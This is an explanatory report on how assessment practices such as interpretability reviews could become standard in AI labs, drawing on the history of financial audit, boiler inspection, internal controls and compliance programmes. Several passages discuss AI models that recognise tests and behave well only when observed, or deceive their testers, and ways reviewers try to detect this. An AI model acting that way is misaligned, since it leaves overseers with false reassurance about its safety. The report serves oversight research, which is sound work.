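# How new internal assessment practices become standard in AI labs: incentives, regulation and precedents from auditing

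## What it means for an assessment practice to be standard

An assessment practice is a repeatable way for an organisation to check its own products or conduct and report the result to a decision-maker. Examples include a food company testing every batch before shipping it and a bank re-examining its lending models each year. The practice is standard when most comparable organisations carry it out routinely, with someone responsible for it, a written method, and results that are used in decisions. Many checks never become standard. Someone invents one, uses it once with good results, then changes jobs or runs into a deadline, and nobody picks it up again.

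AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, run several checks before they decide to release a model, whether inside the company or to the public. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a serious cyberattack. A frontier safety framework is a lab's written policy on which risks it tests for and how it will respond to particular results. A lab usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests and their results, alongside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, describes the pre-deployment evaluations area by area, starting with those under the company's own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

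An interpretability review is a newer kind of assessment that examines a model's internal computations as well as its outputs. These reviews need specialists who are hard to find, and nobody knows yet whether labs will keep doing them. They are therefore a good case for studying how an assessment becomes standard.

### What an interpretability review involves

A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large arrangement of numbers. Training sets some of these numbers, called weights, and the network computes the others, called activations, for each input. An assessment is white-box if the assessors can access the weights and activations, and black-box if they can see only the model's inputs and outputs.

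When a model has finished training and behaves well in every safety test, reviewers might investigate the narrow question of whether it behaves well partly because it recognises that it is in a test. They would run the model on a large set of transcripts, record its activations, and look for patterns that appear only when the text looks like a test. Software would screen the transcripts first, and people would read the ones it flags.

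A pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so the reviewers next suppress the pattern and run the same tests again. If the model now misbehaves more often, its earlier good conduct probably depended to some degree on recognising the test. Suppression can also simply damage a model, so careful reviewers suppress a few unrelated patterns for comparison. If nothing changes, the pattern may well not have been causing the behaviour. The work counts as an assessment, rather than research, only if the reviewers then report to whoever decides on the release what they found, how sure they are and what they could not check.

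Schuett pointed out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that most evaluations look only at what a model does and not at why. They would stop being reliable if models learned to deceive the people testing them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can fully establish alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) from behaviour alone, because alignment concerns what the model optimises for.

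Needing to look inside a model does not mean that the available tools will reveal anything. *Pando* (2026) trained 720 models, each to follow a decision tree one to four levels deep over ten labelled input fields. An agent saw ten questions with the model's answers, sometimes along with readouts from white-box tools, and had to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Where the models explained their decisions truthfully, plain questioning matched or beat every white-box method. White-box access helped only if the readout isolated the features that drove the decision, and most methods failed at that. Following a small decision tree is very different from deception in a frontier model, but the result suggests that reviewers who look inside and skip the interference step could easily give a lab false reassurance.

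### From demonstration to legal obligation

A check like this can be at one of four stages. One is the research demonstration, in which researchers show that a method works on some model, often one they built for the purpose, and no release depends on the result. For example, *How to train your model organism* (2026) trained 163 models with a bias planted in their clinical reasoning, then had an AI auditor try to recover the bias with black-box and white-box tools. The researchers could grade the auditor because they knew what bias they had planted, whereas reviewers of a real release have no known answer to grade against.

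In a pilot, a lab or a partner tries the method on a model that matters and can drop it afterwards without having to explain why. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) proposed pilot audits on medium-sized open models, with measures such as how much of a model an audit covers and how often interventions succeed. A lab can also report a pilot in a release document. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with interpretability methods" during its alignment assessment. By June, Anthropic was citing interpretability analyses in the summary of its system card for Mythos 5.

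A check is routine once staff do it for each release and nobody has to argue for it again. Robert Yin studied how practices become routine in city agencies for RAND's *Changing Urban Bureaucracies*, which traces the life histories of six types of innovation, including police computer systems. He divided the process into improvisation, expansion and "disappearance", when people continue the practice but no longer think of it as new (quoted in *Dissemination and implementation of suicide prevention training in one Scottish region*). Vocabulary can hint at whether a practice has reached this last stage. *Domains and processes for institutionalizing evidence-informed health policy-making* describes a late phase in which people share ready-made terms and no longer explain them, which would suggest that a practice people say they have "experimented with" is still a pilot.

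The legal obligation stage begins with a mandate, which is a legal requirement to carry out or undergo an assessment. The stages need not come in this order. A legislature can require an assessment that no one has piloted, and an assessment can be routine for decades without being legally required. A mandate also doesn't show that anyone does the assessment well.

### Five signs

Five signs help distinguish a standard practice from a check that a lab happens to run. They are this report's own working test, not an established scale.

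1. The lab does it for every release in scope.
2. It has a written method, an owner and a budget.
3. Its result can delay a release.
4. It survives the departure of its champions.
5. Outsiders expect it of every comparable firm.

Researchers in health care and education have worked on the same problem for longer, and their lists overlap with this one. Foote and Knaub's *Seeding long-term, sustainable change in teacher preparation programs* (2018) cites a definition by which a practice is established once it is routine, widespread, legitimised, expected, supported, permanent and resilient.

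Doing a check every time is different from having an organisation that supports it. *A framework and a measurement instrument for sustainability of work practices* (Slaghuis, Strating and colleagues, 2011) measured the two separately, using a questionnaire for former members of improvement teams in Dutch long-term care. A model with two dimensions, what staff do and what the organisation provides, fitted the answers from 112 people better than a model with one. The sample is small and the setting is different, but the distinction also applies to AI labs, where a few enthusiasts can review every model for a year with no budget. Reviewing every release in scope also means little if the scope is narrow, since a lab that exempts minor updates or internal use can keep a perfect record while reviewing very little.

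Method, owner and budget are the easiest to turn into questions. *Assessing the level of institutionalization of donor-funded anti-retroviral therapy (ART) programs* covers 195 health facilities in Uganda. Its 45-item questionnaire includes items on whether manuals lay out the procedure, whether the programme has permanent staff and funding, and whether anyone monitors it. Permanence matters because organisations can keep a practice going on temporary money without building it into their normal work, as *Institutionalization of evidence-informed practices in healthcare settings* points out. An interpretability review that relies on hours borrowed from a research team is in a similar position.

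A new practice usually needs a champion, which puts it at risk if that person leaves. Foote and Knaub followed six American universities after a grant for training physics teachers ran out, and found that a respected advocate was among the most important conditions for sustaining the programme. Three universities made most of the activities part of departmental routine, two continued precariously and one dropped most of them. At the three that succeeded, department heads and administrators also valued the work, so it did not depend on one person. Interpretability seems vulnerable to departures. Its users need a deep understanding of model internals and of specialised software, according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, and a handful of resignations could empty a team.

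None of these lists includes the power to delay a release, which is understandable because a clinic's programme is itself the service, while an assessment exists to inform a decision. For AI labs, this power is arguably the most important sign that an assessment practice is standard, but it is hard to observe. If no review has ever delayed a model, it may be that every model deserved to pass or that nobody would have stopped one. A written rule that certain findings block release is some evidence of the power, and a recorded delay is much stronger evidence. Without it, a review is open to decoupling, which means adopting a practice on paper while making decisions as before. For example, Gomez, Buick and colleagues recount in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on file in 2017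 but still left known software vulnerabilities open to the attackers who used them.

A lab could show four of the five signs on its own, but the fifth, outside expectation, depends on the whole industry. It exists when customers, insurers, journalists or regulators notice that a lab has left out the check and ask why.

### Who checks, and who hears the result

When a lab's own interpretability team examines a new model, it is doing internal review. The team reports to a research head or to the executive who decides whether to release the model, and so ultimately to people who want it released.

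"Internal audit" is sometimes used loosely to mean internal assessment. In corporate governance, it more narrowly means a permanent function that evaluates whether a company's risk management, governance and internal controls work. Internal controls are procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and misconduct. The internal audit function is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors, typically to its audit committee. Schuett uses this narrower meaning in arguing that AI companies need internal audit.

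Schuett explains this using the Three Lines Model, which is common in finance. The first line makes the product and is responsible for the risk. The second provides expertise on risk, and monitors and challenges the first. The third, internal audit, takes no part in core operations. It reports to the board separately because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how reliable that report is.

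An interpretability team would sit in the first or second line. Internal auditors might occasionally test a model themselves, if they had the skills, but they would mostly check whether the team had reviewed every model it was supposed to, whether it had followed its written method, and whether its findings had reached the people who signed off. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, conduct interviews and read documents, because staff under pressure to ship may comply with a safety framework only superficially. Schuett admits that auditors could delay a release by weeks or months, that senior managers may find informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both AI and auditing. At the time, based on public information, no frontier developer seemed to have such an audit function.

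In an external audit, an independent party examines a company's claims or controls and gives an opinion on them, as an accounting firm does with financial statements. Independence means having no financial, personal or contractual ties that could bias the findings, so a separate organisation is not necessarily independent. METR, a research organisation, has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Schuett classifies it as an external auditor but mentions another classification that would count it as internal because it has a contract with the companies.

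Outsiders may also see less of the evidence than insiders do. Gomez and colleagues report that when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. They recommend a chief audit executive inside the lab who can see the most sensitive material and bring in outside specialists. They note that a purely in-house team invites the complaint that the company is judging its own work.

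### Four pressures

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes two pressures on companies to adopt assessment practices. Pressure from above comes from upcoming regulation, while pressure from below comes from companies acting voluntarily to manage risks to their technology and reputation. Companies that act voluntarily have several distinct motives.

Private benefit is what a company gains from the check itself, whatever anyone else does. A lab that finds a flaw before its customers do may save a lot of money. Schuett cites the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price, about $100 billion in market value, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. If private benefit is the main motive, a lab will probably keep running a check even when nobody outside can see it, and drop the check once it costs more than it saves.

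A lab imitates its peers when it adopts a check because comparable firms have it and not having it would look bad. Labs would probably adopt such a check at around the same time and in similar form, possibly without much substance. The two motives can mix. Schuett expects the first AI developer with an internal audit function to get most of the good publicity, a benefit that would shrink as others copied it.

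Professional norms are standards that people bring to work from their training and their professional associations. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global body, requires its members to redo the risk assessment behind their audit plan at least once a year, whoever employs them. Interpretability researchers have no comparable rules for reviewing a release, so professional norms probably put little pressure on them for now.

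Legal compulsion is pressure from a mandate and the penalties behind it. It is the easiest of the four pressures to test because its start is the easiest to date, which lets one compare what companies did before and after a law. Mökander traces legal compulsion for company audits back to Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, under which directors had to give investors accounts that an auditor had checked.

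## Audits and inspections spread before the law required them, 1844–1934

### Britain requires audits twice

The audit requirement that Parliament created in 1844 lasted only twelve years. It came out of a select committee under William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce. The committee had investigated fraudulent companies and concluded that published, audited accounts would help expose them. *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper from a later British investigation of the audit market, lists the Act's requirements. Each company had to appoint auditors every year. Shareholders chose at least one, and if they chose nobody, the Board of Trade appointed one. Directors had to give the auditors the accounts at least 28 days before the general meeting. The auditors then had 14 days to confirm the accounts or report specially on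 them, and every shareholder received a printed copy of the balance sheet and the report.

Much of this would be familiar to a company today, but it worked badly. The Act did not ensure that auditors were competent or independent. Shareholders often did the job themselves, on the theory that people with money in a company would look after it. *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence* (Edwards and West, 2021) describes an 1849 parliamentary inquiry into railway accounts, where witnesses complained that directors in practice picked the auditors. A former railway chairman told the inquiry that he would rather have no audit than one by somebody who depended on the directors.

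In 1856, Parliament stopped requiring audits. Robert Lowe, the minister who introduced the bill, wanted no obstacles to forming companies, so the audit rules moved into a set of model articles that a company could adopt, amend or ignore. These articles were in some ways better than the law they replaced. Auditors had to tell shareholders whether the balance sheet was "full and fair", and they could hire accountants at the company's expense. As a fallback, the *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856* let one fifth of the shareholders, by number and value, ask the Board of Trade to send in inspectors. In 1900, Parliament made audits compulsory again for most companies, though not for banks, and barred directors and officers from auditing their own company.

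For 44 years, most British companies could choose whether to have an audit, and it is hard to say how many did. According to *Development of the statutory financial audit*, the model rules did not apply to many companies, perhaps most. Edwards and West cite a count from 1886 in which 725 of the 943 listed companies with known auditors, or 77%, used professional accountants. The count leaves out companies without a known auditor, so it can't show how many companies had an audit at all. It does show that many were paying for a better audit than the law required, since Parliament did not insist on qualified auditors until 1947.

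### Why a manager might pay to be checked

*Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1983) explains such choices with agency theory, which deals with conflicts when one person runs something on another's behalf. *Auditing and Audit Firms in Germany Before 1931* (Evans, 2003) sets out Watts and Zimmerman's reasoning.

Suppose a founder owns a whole company and spends £100 of its money on a carriage he doesn't need. The carriage costs him the full £100. If he first sells three quarters of the shares, it costs him only £25 and his new shareholders bear the rest. Investors who expect to lose £1,000 this way over the years will offer £1,000 less for the shares. The founder therefore loses that £1,000 when he sells, even if he means to behave well, because he can't prove that he will.

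The founder can sign a contract that limits what he takes out of the company, but such a contract usually relies on figures from accounts that he draws up himself. Suppose an auditor who charges £200 would cut the investors' expected loss from £1,000 to £300. The investors would raise their offer by £700, leaving the founder £500 better off after paying the fee. He would therefore have reason to buy the audit even if no law required it.

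Investors will raise their offer only if they think the auditor would find a problem and report it. Watts and Zimmerman argued that auditors could make this believable by having something to lose, such as a reputation, membership of a professional body, or their own assets in a partnership with unlimited liability.

If the argument is right, audits should have appeared early in firms whose managers did not supply all the capital. Watts and Zimmerman found that they did, and that directors or shareholders did the checking at first. Professionals took over in the mid-nineteenth century in Britain and in the early twentieth in the United States, both times before the law required professional auditors.

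The argument also implies that some companies will want audits more than others. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (Dedman, Kausar and Lennox, 2013) describes how Chow tested this in 1982, using 165 American companies from 1926. In his sample, 79% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange were audited, compared with 48% of those whose shares traded "over the counter", outside any exchange. The audited companies were larger and deeper in debt, and more of their loan conditions depended on accounting figures.

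Edwards and West are more sceptical about whom the auditors served. They studied the "continuous audit", in which accountants checked a company's books throughout the year, at 69 British companies in the second half of the nineteenth century. A large railway might pay £300 for one when the average annual wage was under £50. Directors presented it to shareholders as protection, but Edwards and West conclude that it mainly helped managers to catch errors and dishonesty among their own staff. That is also a private benefit, and it can keep a check going for decades without making managers more answerable to investors. Counts of audited companies can't show whether the audits were kept up to protect shareholders or to help managers. Counts of labs doing interpretability reviews would have the same limit if labs kept the reviews up mostly because they helped engineers to fix their models.

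### American companies before and after 1934

The United States is a better test of what a mandate adds. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required audited accounts in the prospectuses of newly listed companies and allowed investors to sue auditors for negligence. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with the power to require audits of annual reports. The SEC used that power within months.

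For their working paper *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (2021), Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues gathered about 17,000 scanned annual reports from 1,528 public companies, running up to 1940. They used software to search for the phrases with which auditors signed off accounts. The share of companies with an audit rose from under 30% in 1900 to about 80% in 1933, the year before the mandate.

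The audit rate averaged 15.6 percentage points higher after the mandate than before it. But the rate had been climbing for three decades and would presumably have kept climbing, so Bourveau and colleagues adjusted for the trend. They also compared companies newly affected by the mandate with companies that were not. The SEC's rule exempted railways, which had been subject to federal inspection since 1906, and left out over-the-counter companies. Since April 1932, the New York Stock Exchange had been asking companies that listed there to commit to annual audits, so the law required little new of them.

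| Comparison | Estimated rise in the audit rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before and after 1934, unadjusted | 15.6 |
| Before and after, allowing for the long-run trend | 4.3 to 6.0 |
| Exchange-traded companies against over-the-counter companies | 5.7 |
| Other exchange-traded companies against transport companies | 7.9 |
| Companies on other exchanges against those on the New York Stock Exchange | 3.4 |

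Bourveau and colleagues conclude that the mandate raised the audit rate by at most 8 points, but this is their highest estimate, not an upper bound. None of the last three figures is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 7.9 is compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of almost 19 points. The 80% figure is firmer. Because four in five companies were already audited, no mandate could have added more than about 20 points.

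Companies also seem to have chosen their auditors with some care. They favoured firms with many clients and no dominant one, which had less to lose by defying any one client, and firms that had an office nearby or specialised in their industry. If anything, these preferences were stronger before 1934 than after. Bourveau and colleagues suggest that regulation may have weakened the incentive to pick a good auditor. That seems plausible, since a company that buys an audit only to satisfy a rule has less reason to care who does it. However, the differences between the two periods were not always statistically significant.

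### Longer statements and smaller promises

After 1934, the wording of audits changed much more than their number. The statements that auditors attached to annual reports were about 50% longer. The time between the end of the financial year and the auditor's signature grew by 8% at most, and the number of certified accountants per company did not clearly rise above its trend. Auditors were probably writing more without doing much more checking.

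Auditors also began to write less about a company's financial condition and more about its accounting principles. Before 1934, 43% of the statements mentioned the company's financial position or condition, and 3% mentioned accepted accounting principles. Afterwards, the figures were 26% and 38%. At American I. G. Chemical, for example, the same audit firm gave an opinion on the company's financial condition in 1932 and on its compliance with accounting principles in 1935.

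The SEC could have dictated this wording but at first left it to the profession, and auditors went on regulating themselves until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The New York Stock Exchange and the American Institute of Accountants, the profession's national body, had been working together on common practices since the 1920s. They proposed a standard statement in 1931 and another in January 1934, some months before the Exchange Act. The 1934 version was optional but came into general use. The SEC's rule did not cover over-the-counter companies, yet statements at those companies changed in much the same way. This is good evidence that the regulator was not the main cause.

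Auditors had a strong reason to want narrower wording, because an opinion that accounts follow accepted principles is easier to defend in court than a certificate that a company is sound. In the 1920s, the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. had approved the accounts of a company that greatly overstated what its customers owed it. Ultramares, which had lent the company money on the strength of those accounts, sued the auditors. New York's highest court ruled in 1931 (Bourveau and colleagues give 1932) that outsiders could not sue an auditor for ordinary carelessness but might succeed if the carelessness was gross enough to suggest fraud. The case showed that investors expected much more from an audit than auditors thought they were providing, a difference accountants now call the expectation gap. In 1933, nine of the largest audit firms wrote to the Exchange to argue for less verification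 than it wanted.

British judges had already sided with auditors in the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896. One judge said that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and the court held that the auditors had not been negligent in relying on a trusted manager's false figures for the stock in the mill.

Standard wording made audits easier to compare but reduced what auditors promised in each one. Something similar could happen to interpretability reviews if the people who might be sued over them also write the template. Reviewers might then certify only that the lab had followed an accepted method, not that the model is safe.

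### How far the American evidence goes

If the mandate protected investors, it should have made shares in the companies it forced into audits more valuable or easier to trade. Bourveau and colleagues found no significant change in either compared with companies that already had audits, and only weak signs of easier trading compared with companies that were never audited.

The mandate might have benefited the whole market, which a comparison between companies would miss. A fraud at one company makes investors wary of others, so forcing the last few companies into audits might have raised confidence in all of them. Bourveau and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the exchanges with the over-the-counter market, and again found little. I don't think this settles the question, because over-the-counter companies made up less than a tenth of the sample and could have shared in any general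 gain in confidence.

The companies that held out were important despite their small number. Those that never had an audit were larger and more profitable than the rest and more likely to pay dividends, so they had less need of outside money. This fits Watts and Zimmerman's argument, but it also shows a weakness in relying on private incentives, because the companies that can most easily skip a check may be the ones whose failure would hurt the most people. Kreuger & Toll, a conglomerate that ran a pyramid scheme and resisted audits, went bankrupt in 1932, which helped build support for the new laws. The mandate brought in some large companies, and the audit rate weighted by market value rose by about 10 percentage points after 1934.

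The archives are also limited to the annual reports that libraries happened to keep, so a company that published nothing or collapsed early is probably missing. The early figures are especially thin, with only about a dozen identifiable audits for 1900. Other counts roughly agree for the later years, at least for leading companies. Edwards and West cite figures showing that 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange were audited in 1926 and 94% by 1934.

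Not all audits before 1934 were voluntary. The Exchange was demanding them by 1932, and Bourveau and colleagues accept that the threat of legislation may have pushed companies to hire auditors.

### When British companies could stop

A mandate might do more to keep a practice going than to start it. Britain unintentionally created a test of this when it began to exempt private companies from compulsory audit. From January 2004, a private company could opt out if it met two of three conditions: sales of at most £5.6 million, assets of at most £2.8 million, and at most 50 employees. Dedman and colleagues followed 6,274 newly exempt companies until 2006.

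Companies were more likely to keep the audit if they were riskier, wanted to raise capital, had more potential for conflict between owners and managers, or bought other services from their auditor. Tauringana and Clarke (2000), in *The demand for external auditing*, had found a similar pattern among 92 small British companies. Voluntary audits were more common in companies that borrowed more and less common in those whose managers owned more of the shares.

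Over the three years, however, Dedman and colleagues found a strong drift away from audits, which they attributed to companies taking time to respond to the exemption. A Canadian survey they cite found that 73% of newly exempt companies kept the audit in the first year, mostly because lenders required it. Where no mandate applies, the rate can be far lower. About three quarters of the privately held American firms Minnis studied had no audit. These are small businesses, often with owners who can see the books themselves, so the numbers would not carry over to a large public company. Still, a legally required check can look routine even when few companies would choose it voluntarily.

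### Boilers and shared losses

Regular inspection of steam boilers spread without help from investors. A bursting boiler could kill workers and wreck a mill, and few mill owners could judge whether the metal was sound. In the mid-1850s, Manchester manufacturers and engineers, among them William Fairbairn, founded an association whose inspectors examined members' boilers for a subscription. Within a few years, a rival company was selling insurance with inspection, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. Parliament did not require regular examinations of factory boilers until 1901.

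An insurer that has to pay for boiler explosions has its own reason to find corrosion before a boiler fails, and it can refuse to cover an owner who won't make repairs. It also sees thousands of boilers, so it learns which faults matter far sooner than any one owner could. Insurers could learn from explosions because they were frequent and impossible to hide, whereas a false balance sheet can go unnoticed for years. Insurers of AI companies would have much less to learn from if serious losses were rare or hard to trace to a model.

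Legal requirements came earlier for American passenger steamboats, where many of the victims of boiler explosions were travellers with no say in how the owner maintained the boiler. Congress required boiler inspections in 1838 and tightened the rules in 1852, after many more deaths.

### Decades to build a trusted profession

Investors, lenders, stock exchanges and insurers could refuse to deal with a company that would not submit to a check. They also needed an affordable way to tell good checkers from bad ones, which took a long time to develop. Accountants formed associations in Edinburgh and Glasgow in 1853, and accountants in England and Wales received a royal charter in 1880. The leading American auditing textbook first appeared in 1912. By then investors could recognise some firms by name, and the ten largest firms carried out 68% of the audits in Bourveau and colleagues' sample.

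Audits could be slow to spread where the profession was unsettled, as in Germany. Evans found that demand for audits grew slowly there, even though share companies, which separated owners from managers, came to dominate the economy in the second half of the nineteenth century. Two rival branches of the profession fought over regulation, organisation and market share, and auditors themselves lobbied for state regulation. The annual audit stayed voluntary until 1931.

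The share of American companies that were audited took 33 years to rise from below 30% to about 80%. A new check could spread much faster among the leading AI labs, because there are few of them and they watch one another closely. Training enough independent people to carry out the check, and giving outsiders reason to trust those people, may be harder to speed up.

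## Scandals add procedures, internal controls and personal liability, 1938–2007

By 1938, four years after Congress made audits compulsory, investors could expect almost any large listed American company to be audited, but they knew much less about what the auditor had done. TIME's *After McKesson's* reported that the country had some 17,000 certified public accountants, who had passed rigorous examinations but then worked almost free of legal regulation. Auditors chose their own methods, and a dishonest company president could learn what they usually left out.

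### What the auditors of McKesson & Robbins did not check

McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, reported assets of over $87 million for 1937. The SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) summarises findings that about $19 million of these assets did not exist. The fictitious assets were $10 million of inventory, $9 million that customers supposedly owed, and $75,000 in the bank.

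The company's president, known as Frank Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. He ran the scheme with three brothers who also used false names. On paper, McKesson bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which stored the goods until an agency sold them abroad and a private bank in Montreal collected the money. The suppliers, the agency and the bank were all fronts, and the conspirators forged their letters, invoices and statements.

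Price, Waterhouse & Co. had audited Coster's businesses for 14 years, and TIME's *Price, Water-house Pays* describes how he used the audits to win the backing of respectable bankers. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) told its members in a confidential circular that the 1937 audit had taken 21,000 hours. The auditors compared sales with invoices and shipping notices, checked prices against trade journals, and received letters directly from the suppliers confirming the stock they held, but nearly all of this evidence came from the conspirators.

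The auditors did not look at the drugs or write to the customers. Coster had asked them not to write when they discussed it with him, and they thought it unnecessary because the accounts seemed to be in excellent order. The customers were real foreign companies that had never done this kind of business with McKesson, so a few letters might well have exposed the fraud. Until about 1935, the records placed the drugs at McKesson's own plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut, so a visit there might also have exposed it.

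The SEC found that the auditors had broadly done what their profession considered mandatory, which did not include inspecting stock or writing to debtors, though many accountants did both. It also found that the auditors had shown too little vigilance and curiosity, even within the limits of their methods. They spent about 3% of their time on the two units where the fraud took place, although those units reported some 30% of the company's assets.

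Price, Waterhouse maintained that no affordable audit could detect a conspiracy led by a company's own president. The SEC disagreed, arguing that the auditors needed evidence from outside the company's books. Even if the same staff had checked every transaction, they would only have read more forged documents. Similarly, running more tests on an AI model that recognises tests would only produce more unreliable evidence.

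### New procedures in 1939

The profession acted before the SEC reported. In May 1939, five months after the fraud came to light, the council of the American Institute of Accountants adopted new audit procedures, and its members approved a revised version in September. The revised version became the first of the Institute's *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). If stock was material to a company's accounts, auditors now had to attend the stocktaking and watch how staff counted, and they could ask for test counts. If customers owed significant amounts, auditors had to write to them to confirm the debts. Both duties applied only where "practicable and reasonable".

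The Institute's statement limited the auditor's role at a stocktake to judging whether management's figures were credible. The auditor was not there to value the goods and did not guarantee anything. The Institute also maintained that existing methods had proved sufficient with very few exceptions. It warned that clients would have to pay more, and that the profession might not have enough people to attend every stocktake on 31 December, when many companies closed their books.

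The SEC considered writing detailed audit rules itself but left them to the profession, which had already acted. The SEC also wanted auditors to depend less on management. At McKesson, Coster or his comptroller had appointed the auditors by letter, and most directors had no part in the choice. The SEC recommended that a committee of directors who were not company officers nominate the auditors and that shareholders elect them.

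The New York Stock Exchange did not require audit committees of this kind until 1978, and Congress did not put them in charge of hiring auditors until 2002. Changing who controlled the auditor thus took six decades, although the new procedures had been adopted in less than a year. One likely reason for the delay is that managers lost power by giving up the choice of auditor, whereas having auditors attend a stocktake only cost the company money.

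### Internal controls become a legal duty

Auditors who test samples have to rely on a company's internal controls for everything they don't test. Until 1977, American law did not generally require companies to have good ones.

Congress changed this after the Watergate investigations uncovered secret company funds for illegal political donations. The SEC encouraged companies to report their own misconduct, and more than 400 admitted to questionable or illegal payments, including over $300 million to foreign officials, politicians and parties. Companies had often disguised the payments as ordinary expenses or kept them off the books, so their auditors, and sometimes their directors, did not know about them.

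The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 prohibited bribing foreign officials. It also required public companies, even those that did no business abroad, to keep accurate books and a system of internal accounting controls. The controls had to give reasonable assurance that managers authorised transactions, that staff recorded them properly, and that nobody had access to the company's assets without permission. Companies also had to compare the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals, which at McKesson would have meant checking that the drugs existed.

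Managers complained that they could not tell how much control was reasonable. In 1988, Congress defined reasonable control as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs, and limited criminal liability to people who knowingly evaded the controls or knowingly failed to set them up. The SEC had proposed in 1979 that managers report publicly on whether their controls worked, but withdrew the proposal the next year. Investors usually had no way to find out whether a company's legally required controls worked.

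### Agreeing on what "effective" means

Even a willing auditor would have had trouble giving an opinion on a company's controls. Auditors compare accounts with accepted accounting principles, but there was no accepted standard for controls.

At a small company, one employee might both approve and pay invoices while the owner reads every bank statement. One auditor might call these controls ineffective because the same person does both jobs, while another might accept the owner's reading as a substitute. Neither would be wrong, but an investor who saw "effective" in one company's report and "ineffective" in another's would not know whether the companies' controls differed or only the auditors' judgments did.

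Five American accounting and finance associations sponsored a commission on fraudulent accounts, led by James Treadway, a former SEC commissioner. In 1987 the commission recommended that its sponsors develop common guidance on internal control. Their joint committee, known as COSO, published *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* in 1992. The framework defined internal control as a process that gives reasonable assurance about a company's operations, financial reporting and compliance with the law.

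The framework divides the process into five components. Leaders set the tone for honest conduct (control environment), and someone works out what could go wrong (risk assessment). Staff carry out specific checks (control activities), people receive the information their jobs require (information and communication), and someone checks over time that all of this still happens (monitoring). Controls are effective if all five components are present and working. In the invoice example, both auditors would have to ask whether the owner's reading would catch a false payment and whether the owner does it each month, though they could still reach different answers.

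The framework was voluntary, and it became nearly universal among American public companies only after 2003, when the SEC told managers to judge their controls against a recognised framework and named COSO's as suitable. Lawmakers could rely on criteria that the profession had already used for a decade. Interpretability reviewers have no such criteria yet, so if a law required them to certify a review as adequate, each could mean something different by "adequate".

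### A discount on fines

The US sentencing guidelines of 1991 gave companies a financial reason to run a compliance programme, the set of rules, training, monitoring and reporting channels meant to prevent and detect crimes by a company's staff. Congress had created the US Sentencing Commission in a 1984 reform, when senators worried that companies could write off small fines as a cost of doing business. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, recount that the Commission first considered basing fines either on a company's blame or on the harm it did and the chance of detection. After hearings with businesses, lawyers and federal agencies, it settled on rewarding companies that policed themselves.

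A court starts with a base fine, usually the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and an amount from a table for the offence. It then calculates a culpability score, which sets the lowest and highest multiples of the base fine. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2024) still follows this order.

The score starts at five points. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2005) subtract three points for an effective compliance programme and two for full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility. The two-point reduction rises to five if the company also reports the offence promptly, before any government investigation.

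Suppose junior employees commit a fraud without their managers' knowledge, no other points apply, and the base fine is $10 million. The outcomes would be as follows.

| What the company did | Score | Multiples | Range of fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme, no cooperation | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10 million to $20 million |
| No programme, but cooperated and accepted responsibility | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0.6 to 1.2 | $6 million to $12 million |
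| Effective programme, no cooperation | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Effective programme, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5 million to $2 million |
| No programme, but reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

A programme can therefore save a company millions, particularly if the company also cooperates. A company that reports itself gets the smallest fine even without a programme, but it would need some other way to discover the crime in time.

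If a senior manager took part in the offence and the company had 1,000 or more employees, the court would add four points to its culpability score, as in some of the plea agreements in Law Insider's *Culpability Score*. With nothing taken off, the score would be nine and the fine $18 million to $36 million. The company would also usually lose credit for its programme.

Courts have hardly ever given the credit. Grilli and colleagues found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced from 1992 to 2021 received it, and that almost 90% had no programme at all. They suggest that lacking a programme may contribute to prosecution. The data cannot establish this because it excludes companies that avoided prosecution. About 70% of the offenders had fewer than 50 employees, and firms that small may rarely have programmes anyway.

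The guidelines probably had more influence before cases reached court. From 1999, Justice Department guidance told prosecutors to consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. Companies with convincing programmes may therefore have been less likely to face sentencing, which would help explain why so few received the credit. In 2004 the Commission made its criteria stricter by spelling out the board's role, extending training to senior staff and asking companies to encourage ethical conduct. Grilli and colleagues, who work for the Commission, consider the wide acceptance of these criteria its guidelines' most significant achievement, though acceptance is easier to show than any reduction in crime.

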